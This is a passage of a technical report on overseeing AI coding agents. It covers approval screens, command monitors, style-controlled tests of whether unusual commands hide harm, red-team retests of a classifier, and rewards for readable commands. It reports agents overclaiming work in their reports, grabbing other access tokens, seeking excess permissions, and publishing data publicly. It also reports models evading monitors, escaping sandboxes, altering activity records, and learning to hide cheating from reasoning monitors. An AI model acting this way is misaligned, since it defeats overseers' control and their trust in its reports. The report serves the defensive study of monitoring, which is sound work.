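Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens could be from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. The better screens also made people slightly more reluctant to approve harmless actions. When harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the last two screens did equally badly, with seven harmful approvals out of 30 each. A single sentence about the consequence may be too short for these cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the steps that led to it.

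The best-performing screen quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect, but it didn't label the action a violation. The "relation to the task" row above likewise shows that the user didn't mention the database timeout and leaves the reviewer to decide whether that matters. Quoting the request is better than paraphrasing it, because a paraphrase such as "update the timeouts" would make the second change look authorized.

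Approval should cover only the exact command on the screen. If the agent changes an argument afterward, the software should check the command again. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone. In this example, a snapshot could restore `settings.py`, so a mistake would be easy to reverse. They would also let users specify whether they are refusing one command or an entire approach. After one of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, it carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Here, the reviewer may want to refuse this edit but let the agent try a narrower one. But if a reviewer refuses to let an agent read a password file, the refusal should usually cover every other way of reading it.

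Such a screen takes too long for routine use, since reviewing 100,000 commands at 33 seconds each would take more than 900 hours. Reviewing only the roughly 408 commands that the classifier in the earlier example would block in a day would take under four hours. The screen is most useful for cases that automated checks can't decide, where it can show the reviewer the missing information so that the system doesn't have to refuse the command automatically.

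### When the summary misleads

A language model could summarize the whole screen as "Updates the request timeout in `settings.py`." That is true but leaves out the database timeout, so a reviewer who trusted it would be worse off than one who read the list of changes.

The agent that proposed the command is an especially poor choice to write the summary. It may describe what it meant to do instead of what the command did, and an agent following planted instructions may describe the action in a way that helps the attacker. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with records of what they had read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, its report was misleading because it claimed a complete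 review or didn't mention the gap. The reports covered long tasks rather than single commands, so the rates don't carry over to approval prompts, but they are a good reason to base the approval screen on recorded events instead of the agent's account.

If a separate model describes the commands, reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's account, but the description can still omit something. Comments, variable names or text that an attacker has placed in a file can also mislead the second model. Reviewers may not notice these errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. In a later study with 12 participants, the researchers tried an interface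 that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

A program can fill in most of the review screen without a model by listing changed files and settings, copying the user's words and marking missing records. Wu and colleagues' effects reports for Caper already include information about what the observation covered. If a model adds a sentence, each claim in it should link to the event that supports it, and the list of changes should stay visible.

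Even a summary built from records can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where data came from without calling a language model, detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. It found 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier actions, but only 51 when some records were missing. They recommend testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries, but didn't test this in their study.

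### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may give users more to think about than a single command does. It describes the purpose of the work, which they usually understand, and they see it before the agent has spent time on the task.

But the two rates don't show that people catch more harm in plans. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated, misses a requirement or isn't the approach they prefer. Most commands are probably routine and deserve approval. If only ten in 100,000 were harmful, a reviewer could catch every one while rejecting 0.01% of commands. At a rejection rate of 3%, at least 2,990 of the 3,000 rejected commands would be harmless. The rates also don't account for how often people are asked. At these rates, a session with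 one plan and 50 permission prompts would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle which commands the agent will run. An agent told to "clean up old branches" could delete them locally or on the remote, and the user might object only to the remote deletion. To test whether human review works better on plans than on commands, researchers could put the same harmful step in the plan for some users and only in a later command for others. They would need to include harmless plans and commands too, so that a group that rejected more of everything wouldn't appear to be better at spotting harm.

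## Testing whether an unusual style can hide a harmful step

A monitor may miss a harmful command because it can't work out what an unusual command does, or because it has learned to ignore commands that look like that one. The command's style may also be irrelevant, as when an ordinary command runs a harmful script that the monitor never read. A plainer style would help with an unreadable command but not with a harmful script, so a team needs to know which problem it has.

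### What has evidence so far

Researchers have found the most evidence for harm hidden behind ordinary commands. Wu and colleagues' hidden-harm tasks used commands as plain as `make go`, yet most of the tasks ended in harm under auto mode. Players of the browser game likewise did worst when a familiar script name hid the harm. SABER, by Hu and colleagues, records what each command changes in the project because a safe and an unsafe choice can both look plausible and differ only in the changes they leave.

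There is some evidence that unreadable commands can hide a harmful step, mostly from simple monitors. In Liu and colleagues' test, simple text patterns caught 24% to 54% of disguised harmful commands, depending on the kind of disguise. CARE's static checks caught 84% to 98%, and the model judge caught 94% to 100%, though the judge may have flagged commands for looking strange rather than for being harmful.

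Liu and colleagues also found that all eleven guards in their study denied a smaller share of the 600 attack commands that a model wrote than of the dangerous commands in the main test. CARE's static checks, for example, denied 54.0% of the model's commands and 75.9% of the others. The model's style could have hidden the harm, but the gap could also have other causes. The two sets of commands did different things, and 151 of the 600 didn't run successfully even with no guard, so letting those through would have done no harm.

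Nobody appears to have published a case in which a monitor missed an agent's harmful command because it had been adjusted to accept the agent's style. A rebuilt baseline or a broad exemption could cause such a miss. It would leave no alert, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Habit and concealment

An agent that usually writes files with long inline scripts will probably use one when it overwrites the wrong file. The harmful command then looks odd only because most of the agent's commands do. The agent is concealing the command only if it picks a style because that style makes the monitor less likely to stop the command.

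Anthropic has recorded several harmful actions by agents that showed no sign of concealment. In one case from its incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched environment variables and settings files for other access tokens. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, sought a role with full administrative control. These agents were apparently trying to finish their tasks.

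Models have also shown signs of deliberate evasion, though not through command style. When AISI told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents still described what they were doing openly in their written reasoning.

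Because a single command can't show whether its style came from habit or from an attempt to hide, a team can compare how the agent writes harmful and harmless commands for similar jobs. If the agent uses inline scripts for 30% of both harmless and harmful file transfers, for example, habit is enough to explain the style. If it uses them for 30% of harmless transfers but 70% of harmful ones, something about the harmful task changes how the agent writes, but the reason could be that the job is more complicated.

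To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell the agent in some runs that a monitor reads its commands, and in others that none does. If its style changed only in harmful runs where it was told of a monitor, the change would be hard to explain as habit. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, so such instructions can change behaviour. The unmonitored runs may not be a clean comparison, because a model that suspects it is being tested may also suspect a monitor, even when told there is none. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

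The monitor should block the harmful action whether the agent's unusual style is a habit or an attempt to hide something. The distinction matters when the team fixes a monitor that missed the action, because a habit will probably remain after the team retunes the monitor, while an agent that is hiding something may change its style in response.

### Crossing style with effect

To measure what style does to a monitor, a team can write the same action in several styles, give each version a harmless twin, and compare the verdicts. Here is the design for one action, copying a folder of reports to another machine:

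| Style | Harmless: to the company's backup server | Harmful: to an unknown outside server |
|---|---|---|
| Human-typical | Written as people in the company's logs write it | The same, with only the destination changed |
| Agent-typical | Written as the current agent usually writes it | The same, with only the destination changed |
| Unusual but valid | Written in a form that neither normally uses | The same, with only the destination changed |

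The harmless column matters as much as the harmful one, because without it a monitor that blocked everything strange would get a perfect score on the bottom row. The idea is the same as in Wu and colleagues' safe twins, except that here each pair also appears in three styles.

The human-typical versions should come from recorded sessions, because people who try to write "normally" for a test may tidy up their commands. The agent-typical versions should come from logs of the model and harness the team uses. The team can create the unusual versions by rewriting the human ones. It should keep variable names equally informative in every version, since misleading names alone could change a model judge's verdict.

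The team uses the sandbox to make sure every version has the same effect. They run each version from the same snapshot and record which files that version read and changed and what it tried to send. A proxy like Sistla and colleagues' can record network requests, so the team can check that two versions would have sent the same data to the same place.

If the records differ, the team should rewrite or discard that version. A version that opens an extra password file performs a different action, even if the final copy is identical. The team should also discard any harmful version that crashes before doing anything, or the test will count a miss against the monitor for allowing a command that did no damage.

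The monitor should then judge the stored commands with the same user request and session history each time. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses a similar method to test guards on simulated infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or rotating a storage key. Each hazardous case has a harmless twin with the same change in its status readings, so a guard can't tell them apart just by detecting a change. Every guard also judges the same saved proposals, because if the agent made new ones for each guard, differences in results could come from the proposals rather than the guards.

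The team should test the production monitor with its current baseline and exemptions, because a fresh copy wouldn't have learned to ignore anything. Rerunning the test without the exemptions would show whether they cause any misses, and rerunning it with an older baseline would show whether gradual learning causes any.

### Reading the results

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless commands and misses 10% of harmful ones when both are in human-typical style. The table gives three invented results for the agent-typical style. "Separation" is the distance between the average scores of harmless and harmful commands, in standard deviations, assuming the scores follow bell curves as in the earlier threshold example.

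| Result | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-typical style | 1% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Agent-typical: more suspicion | 3% | 4% | 3.6 |
| Agent-typical: more tolerance | 0.3% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Agent-typical: more confusion | 3% | 20% | 2.7 |

In the "more suspicion" row, the unusual style makes the monitor more likely to flag everything. It triples the false alarms and doesn't hide harmful steps. Lowering the threshold for human-typical commands would have produced about the same result, so the lower miss rate isn't a sign that the monitor understands the commands better.

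A rise in misses suggests that the style is hiding harmful steps, but the harmless column is needed to explain why. If false positives fall at the same time, the monitor is flagging commands in this style less often whether or not they are harmful, as it would if it had learned to ignore them. The team should then check its exemptions and its baseline. If false positives rise along with misses, as in the "more confusion" row, the monitor is worse at telling harmless and harmful commands apart, which suggests it can't interpret them. Lowering the threshold would then catch more harm but raise false alarms still further, so normalization or a trial run would be a better remedy.

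In statistics, style and harmfulness interact when style changes the monitor's response to harmful commands by a different amount from its response to harmless ones. The "more tolerance" row shows a large interaction in percentage points, because the share of harmful commands flagged falls by 10 points and the share of harmless ones by only 0.7. But the harmless share started at 1%, so it could fall by at most 1 point. The separation is unchanged, so the monitor can still tell harmful commands from harmless ones as well as before. The "more confusion" row shows an interaction in separation as well as in percentage points, which is a stronger sign that the monitor can't read the commands.

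Real scores may not follow bell curves. If the monitor produces a score and not just a verdict, the team can avoid assuming that they do by comparing misses at several false-positive rates. The team should also look at the human-typical row by itself. If the monitor misses 60% of harmful commands in every style, the text of the missed commands probably doesn't reveal the harm, and changing the style won't help.

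### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. For two independent samples of equal size with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of cases in each style. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the two rates were equal, the test would report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. The team therefore needs about 200 harmful cases per style, or 600 for the three styles.

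| Difference to detect | Cases per style |
|---|---|
| Misses: 10% or 30% | 60 harmful |
| Misses: 10% or 20% | 200 harmful |
| Misses: 10% or 15% | 680 harmful |
| False positives: 1% or 3% | 760 harmless |
| False positives: 1% or 0.3% | 2,060 harmless |

With 50 harmful cases per style, the test would detect the difference between 10% and 20% only about three times in ten, so the team could conclude very little from a result of "no significant difference". Comparing both of the other styles with the human-typical one also makes a false finding more likely, because there are two comparisons. Using a 2.5% significance level for each comparison corrects for this but increases the number of harmful cases needed to about 240 per style.

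The test needs more harmless commands than harmful ones because false positives are rare, but harmless commands are easy to collect from the agent's logs.

The figure of 200 applies when each style is tested on a different set of actions. In the crossed design, the same actions appear in every style, so the team should use a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the actions whose verdict differs between two styles. If the agent's style raised misses from 10% to 20% without turning any misses into catches, about 76 actions would be enough. If verdicts in the two styles were unrelated, the paired test would still need about 200. A team that doesn't know which to expect should plan for 200.

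Near-copies can make a test look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues' 250 disguised commands were five versions each of 50 originals. If the verdicts on any two versions of the same command were correlated at 0.5, the 250 would estimate the overall catch rate about as precisely as 83 independent commands. The researchers separately rewrapped 65 dangerous Bash commands for three other shells, and CARE's verdict changed on seven commands for each shell. Most of those changes came from one cluster of similar commands, so they are closer to one finding than to seven.

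### Held-out styles and new models

Once a team has tuned its monitor on the styles in its test, a good score on those styles no longer shows how the monitor would handle a new one. The team should set some styles aside before tuning and not show them to whoever writes the rules or the classifier's instructions. Setting aside individual commands isn't enough, because commands from the same template differ only in details.

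Liu and colleagues took this precaution when they divided 1,862 commands between tuning and testing, keeping all commands from the same template family on the same side. For another test, they divided entries from GTFOBins by program, so that none of the 69 test commands used a program that the rule writers had drawn on. CARE's F1 score was 68.9% on that test, compared with 85.6% on the main one. The two tests contain different harmful and harmless commands, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar programs, but it is a reason not to assume that the main score would hold for them.

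A held-out style works for only one round of fixes. If the team studies the harmful steps the monitor missed in that style and changes the monitor in response, the style becomes tuning data, and the next round needs a new one.

The team should rerun the whole test at each model release, replacing the agent-typical row with commands in the new version's style and leaving the other rows unchanged. If misses rise only in the new row, the agent's new style is the likely cause. If they rise in the unchanged rows too, the monitor itself has changed. The old agent-typical row is also worth keeping while some users are still on the previous version.

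A new version of the monitor is also a reason to rerun the test. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes plans for periodic tests of monitors, triggered by new monitor versions or by rising risk from the monitored models.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

The best-documented held-out test of this kind is a two-week pilot that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier would block them. The attacks came from three datasets, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo also used existing monitoring benchmarks and live attack exercises.

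Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as the state of the Git repository and whether it was public. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the two sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

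The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the held-out result is better evidence that the changes generalized. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If auto mode had missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks at first, it would now miss 60 of those and about 18 of the other 880, for a total of 78, or 7.8%.

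This is good evidence that more context helped the classifier catch new attacks. It doesn't show the effect of style, because nobody varied the style while keeping the action and the context fixed. The improvement could have come entirely from commands that the classifier could already interpret but couldn't judge without more context.

The lessons Apollo Research drew from the exercise concern other problems: when a monitor should step in, what counts as a user's authorization, where information may safely go, and how much the monitor should see. Anthropic also published no false-positive rate for the retest, so some of the additional catches could have come from the monitor flagging more actions overall.

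An attack inserted into an existing session may also stand out from the commands around it if the person or model that wrote it has different habits from the session's agent. An agent that misbehaved in its usual style wouldn't give the monitor that clue. Apollo could test this by writing each held-out attack in both its writer's style and the agent's, checking in a sandbox that the two versions do the same thing, and adding a harmless counterpart for each.

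## Keeping agents' commands readable

Normalization, trial runs and better review screens help a monitor handle whatever commands the agent writes. A team that controls the harness or the training can also try to keep commands plain from the start by replacing the shell with narrower tools, asking the agent for simple syntax, or making readability part of the reward.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability (investigators can reconstruct what an agent did) from legibility (people can understand it). A complete log of dense one-liners is auditable but not very legible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves open whether every action must be legible or whether tools that interpret the record could be enough. Normalization and effects reports already provide some of this interpretation, so plain commands matter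 most where those methods fail or take too long.

### Typed tools instead of an open shell

A typed tool accepts only named arguments of fixed kinds. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, define a program's behaviour through actions of this sort. In their notation, a tool for reading part of a file might be:

`read_lines(path: File, start: Number, end: Number): (text: String)`

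The agent reads lines 40 to 60 of `settings.py` by supplying the path and the two line numbers. It can't switch from `sed` to inline Python, because neither is available. The monitor doesn't have to parse shell syntax and only has to check whether the path is allowed. The agent can still change which tools it calls and in what order, but those changes are easy to count. Meng and colleagues would also use the same action names in the interface, the code and the log, so an investigator wouldn't have to work out which log entries belong to which action.

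Typed tools are less flexible than a shell. One shell line can search a folder of logs, count the errors in each file and sort the totals. With typed tools, the agent needs several calls, each of which adds its result to the prompt, or a developer has to build a tool for that job. ShellPlan kept the shell but restricted its syntax. Under that restriction, the number of tasks completed fell only slightly for frontier models but by nearly half for smaller models.

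An agent's work determines how narrow its tools can be. After reinforcement learning, Sutawika and colleagues' larger code-search model used almost only `rg` and `sed`, so a search tool and a line-reading tool would probably cover most of what it does. An agent that repairs servers would need many more tools.

*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes how to build structured commands for desktop programs such as Blender and LibreOffice. Developers map the program's own operations to commands, keep the current state in a file the agent can inspect, and check the finished document as well as the exit status. The design is meant to help agents work, but a monitor could use the same inspection commands before and after an action to see what changed. The agent may still have to click if the program hides its state, has no operations that other software can call, or shows its results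 only on the screen.

Typed arguments restrict the form of an action more than its content. The tool `run_python(code: String)` is typed, but its one argument can hold any script. The LinkedIn agent could likewise have used its general shell tool to bypass any limits on its other tools. Even a file-writing tool accepts any text, so the agent in Ji and colleagues' test could change `jobs.json` without review.

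A team can give the agent typed tools for common jobs and keep the shell, with stricter checks, for the rest. If typed tools handled 95% of 100,000 actions a day, Caper's trial runs and approvals would add about five hours of waiting instead of about 100. The shell's share of actions would also be a simple measure of drift. If it rose from 5% to 15% with a new model version, the team could check whether the agent's tasks had changed or it had started using the shell for jobs the typed tools cover.

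### Asking for plain commands

The easiest method is to add a few lines to the agent's standing instructions, such as "use an ordinary program instead of an inline script where one will do" and "give variables meaningful names". Instructions can change how an agent works. As described earlier, two instructions more than doubled how often Claude Opus 4.6 inspected a file or folder before acting on it.

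The evidence on code quality is less encouraging. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and retested ten techniques. When a model had one attempt, asking for quality barely changed the code's complexity or its scores from model judges, and an automatic analyser found more maintainability problems. The paper also describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Agents given guidance about quality started with better code, but it deteriorated as fast as code written without the guidance.

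Instructions about commands may work better than instructions about code quality, because "use `sed` to read part of a file" is easier to follow than "write maintainable code". A team should still check commands from late in long sessions, when the instructions may have less influence.

The harness can also enforce a style by refusing to run a command and giving a reason, such as "inline script over ten lines; save it to a file first". *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tests how agents respond to such messages. The paper's software, ToolPulse, checks for wasteful or careless tool use, such as making the same call three times in a row or editing a file the agent hasn't opened. It can stop a call before it runs or add a message to the result. Three models each attempted 90 bug fixes without help and with each of four kinds of message, 1,350 runs in total.

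The messages often changed what the agent did next, but the change didn't always last. Agents stopped repeating a call after 80 of 164 messages, but in 60 of those 80 cases they later repeated calls again. After 86 messages about unopened files, they made a proper correction 41 times, usually by reading the file before editing it again. Short reminders worked best overall, leading to a proper correction 67.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% to 59.2% for the more elaborate messages.

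Agents fixed about as many bugs with help (between 99 and 105 of 270) as without it (101). The study also can't show how many of the corrections the messages caused, because agents sometimes correct themselves. In a small pilot, one model working without help repeated a call three times and moved on immediately each time.

None of these messages concerned command style, which may be harder to change this way. An agent has a reason to abandon a call that keeps failing, but not a dense script that works.

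A vague refusal can also lead the agent to take unnecessary steps. In one pilot task, a testing package was missing, and the unassisted agent installed it. An agent that received general prompts to reconsider first tried to write alternative code, and returned to installing the package only after more failures. A refusal over style should therefore name the exact construct to change. As with parse failures, the log should record the reason for the retry, and the safety monitor should judge the rewritten command as a new one.

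### Rewarding readable commands

Instructions and refusals leave the model itself unchanged, so its habits may return when they are removed. Reinforcement learning could change the habits by adding a readability term to the reward:

R = task success − λ × difficulty of reading

Task success is 1 or 0. Suppose difficulty is a score from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. In this invented example, an agent can approach a task in three ways. Dense scripts succeed 90% of the time and have a difficulty of 0.8. Plain commands succeed 88% of the time, with a difficulty of 0.2. A minimal attempt, with one or two trivial commands and a guess, succeeds 60% of the time, with a difficulty of 0.05. The table gives the average reward for each:

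| λ | Dense scripts | Plain commands | Minimal attempt | Success rate of the best-paid approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.599 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 88% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 60% |

When the penalty weight λ is 0.02, the penalty is too small to matter, and dense scripts still earn the most reward. At 0.2, the agent's success rate falls by two percentage points, but its commands are much plainer. At 2, the penalty is so large that the agent earns the most reward by attempting very little. The useful range depends on the tasks, so a value that works for searching code could be too high for repairing servers.

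Researchers have observed a similar trade-off in code without reinforcement learning. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) describes steering models towards readable code by adjusting their internal activations as they write. Stronger steering generally made the code less correct, but at one setting a 14-billion-parameter model wrote significantly more readable code and lost only 0.79% in correctness.

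On hard tasks, an agent can learn to give up even if the penalty is moderate. If plain commands succeed only 5% of the time and λ is 1, trying earns an average of 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, while doing nothing earns 0. Applying the penalty only to successful runs fixes this, because trying then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares both types of reward for fast code, including some that give credit for speed only if the code is correct.

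The team also has to decide how to measure reading difficulty. Length is easy to count, but penalizing it encourages the dense one-liners the team wants to avoid. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models' written reasoning. After 200 training steps with a length penalty, a judge's rating of how complete and understandable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on one set of science questions. Kadam found that models learn to game single automatic measures of quality, sometimes by writing trivial code.

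A measure that is harder to game would test whether a reader understands a command. A small model could predict the command's effects from its text, and the team could score the prediction against an effects report. This would penalize `make go`, which is easy to read but reveals little about what it will do. But it would also discourage agents from running a project's own scripts, which they often need to do.

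### Prover–verifier games

The idea of using a weaker model to test readability comes from earlier work on mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

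The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier in two roles. The "helpful" prover had to do so with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover with incorrect ones. Each new verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it learned to detect subtler errors.

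By the end of training, the model solved far more problems than it had at the start, and people could check its helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the other model. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

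A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one ten times smaller than that made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, perhaps because the prover could anticipate its mistakes. If the same is true of commands, a frontier model would be a poor choice to score the readability of another frontier model's commands.

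Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Together, the models got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original game. They note that their version of the game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

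A second model could rewrite each of an agent's commands in plain syntax. The rewritten command must have the same effects as the original, whereas a rewritten mathematical solution only has to keep the same answer. Confirming that the effects match may take a trial run. The harness would also have to run the rewritten version, so that reviewers approve the command that runs.

Nobody appears to have tried either method on shell commands. Even for ordinary code, Kadam found no well-documented study that used a learned readability score as a reward in reinforcement learning and then measured the result independently.

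### Learning to look harmless

Rewarding a model for convincing its checker can be dangerous. As Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover, people became worse at judging its solutions. The researchers wanted this because they needed hard examples for the verifier, but training could accidentally teach an agent the same skill if its reward depended on satisfying a monitor.

Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning on coding tasks. The penalty didn't stop most of the cheating, and the model learned to hide its intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's recommendation against putting strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) cites the same experiments as a reason to audit the code a model submits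 instead of its reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a small coding model to pass the tests it was given while evading a reasoning monitor. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests without revealing this in its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating solutions.

These experiments concern reasoning, so applying their results to commands is an inference. Harm could be harder to hide in commands than in reasoning, because a model can carry out a plan without mentioning it in its reasoning, but it can't delete a file without taking an action that deletes it. A monitor that checks effects can still detect the deletion.

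In another way, harm could be easier to hide in commands than in written reasoning. OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, but commands are closer to ordinary output, which models routinely adapt to a requested style. This difference may be shrinking, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning.

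An agent can also learn to satisfy a monitor that isn't part of the reward. If the monitor blocks commands during training and a block makes the task fail, the agent gets more reward by writing commands that pass. Discarding the blocked runs doesn't solve this, because training still reinforces the runs that passed. The team could train in an isolated environment where the monitor records its verdicts without blocking anything, but harmful shortcuts that completed the task would then get full reward. Penalizing harmful effects would be safer than penalizing suspicious text, although the agent could still learn to cause harm that the effects report doesn't cover.

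### Keeping the style score separate

A team could respond to this objection by rewarding only readability and keeping the safety monitor's verdict out of training. The agent would then get no direct reward for looking harmless.

Anwar and colleagues' attempt to repair their deceptive model gives this some support. They rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict, without using feedback from the monitor. The monitor then caught 37.4% of cheating solutions, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning wasn't the main cause, because rewarding length alone raised the catch rate only to 3.9%. Still, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating, and the experiment tested a small model's reasoning, not an agent's commands.

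The style and safety scores may also be hard to keep separate. A model asked to rate readability might give a lower score to any command that looks alarming, such as one that deletes a folder. The agent could then learn to put deletions in a script with an innocent name. The team can check for this by having the style scorer rate pairs of commands that differ only in whether the destination is harmful. If the harmful versions consistently score worse, the style score includes a safety judgment. The scorer should also rate any scripts the agent writes, or the agent can improve its score by moving complicated code out of the command.

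Even a neutral style score could make harm harder to detect if the safety monitor had been using odd style as a clue. To test this, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with only the task reward and one with the style score added, and give both the same tasks with harmful shortcuts available. They would identify harm from its effects and set the safety monitor to the same false-positive rate for both copies.

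Suppose both copies take a harmful shortcut in 10% of runs. If the monitor catches 80% of the first copy's shortcuts but only 60% of the second's, the style reward has doubled undetected harm, from 2% of runs to 4%. If it catches 90% of the second's, the style reward has halved undetected harm to 1%. Testing a third copy, rewarded for passing the safety monitor, would show how much concealment is prevented by keeping the style reward separate from that monitor.
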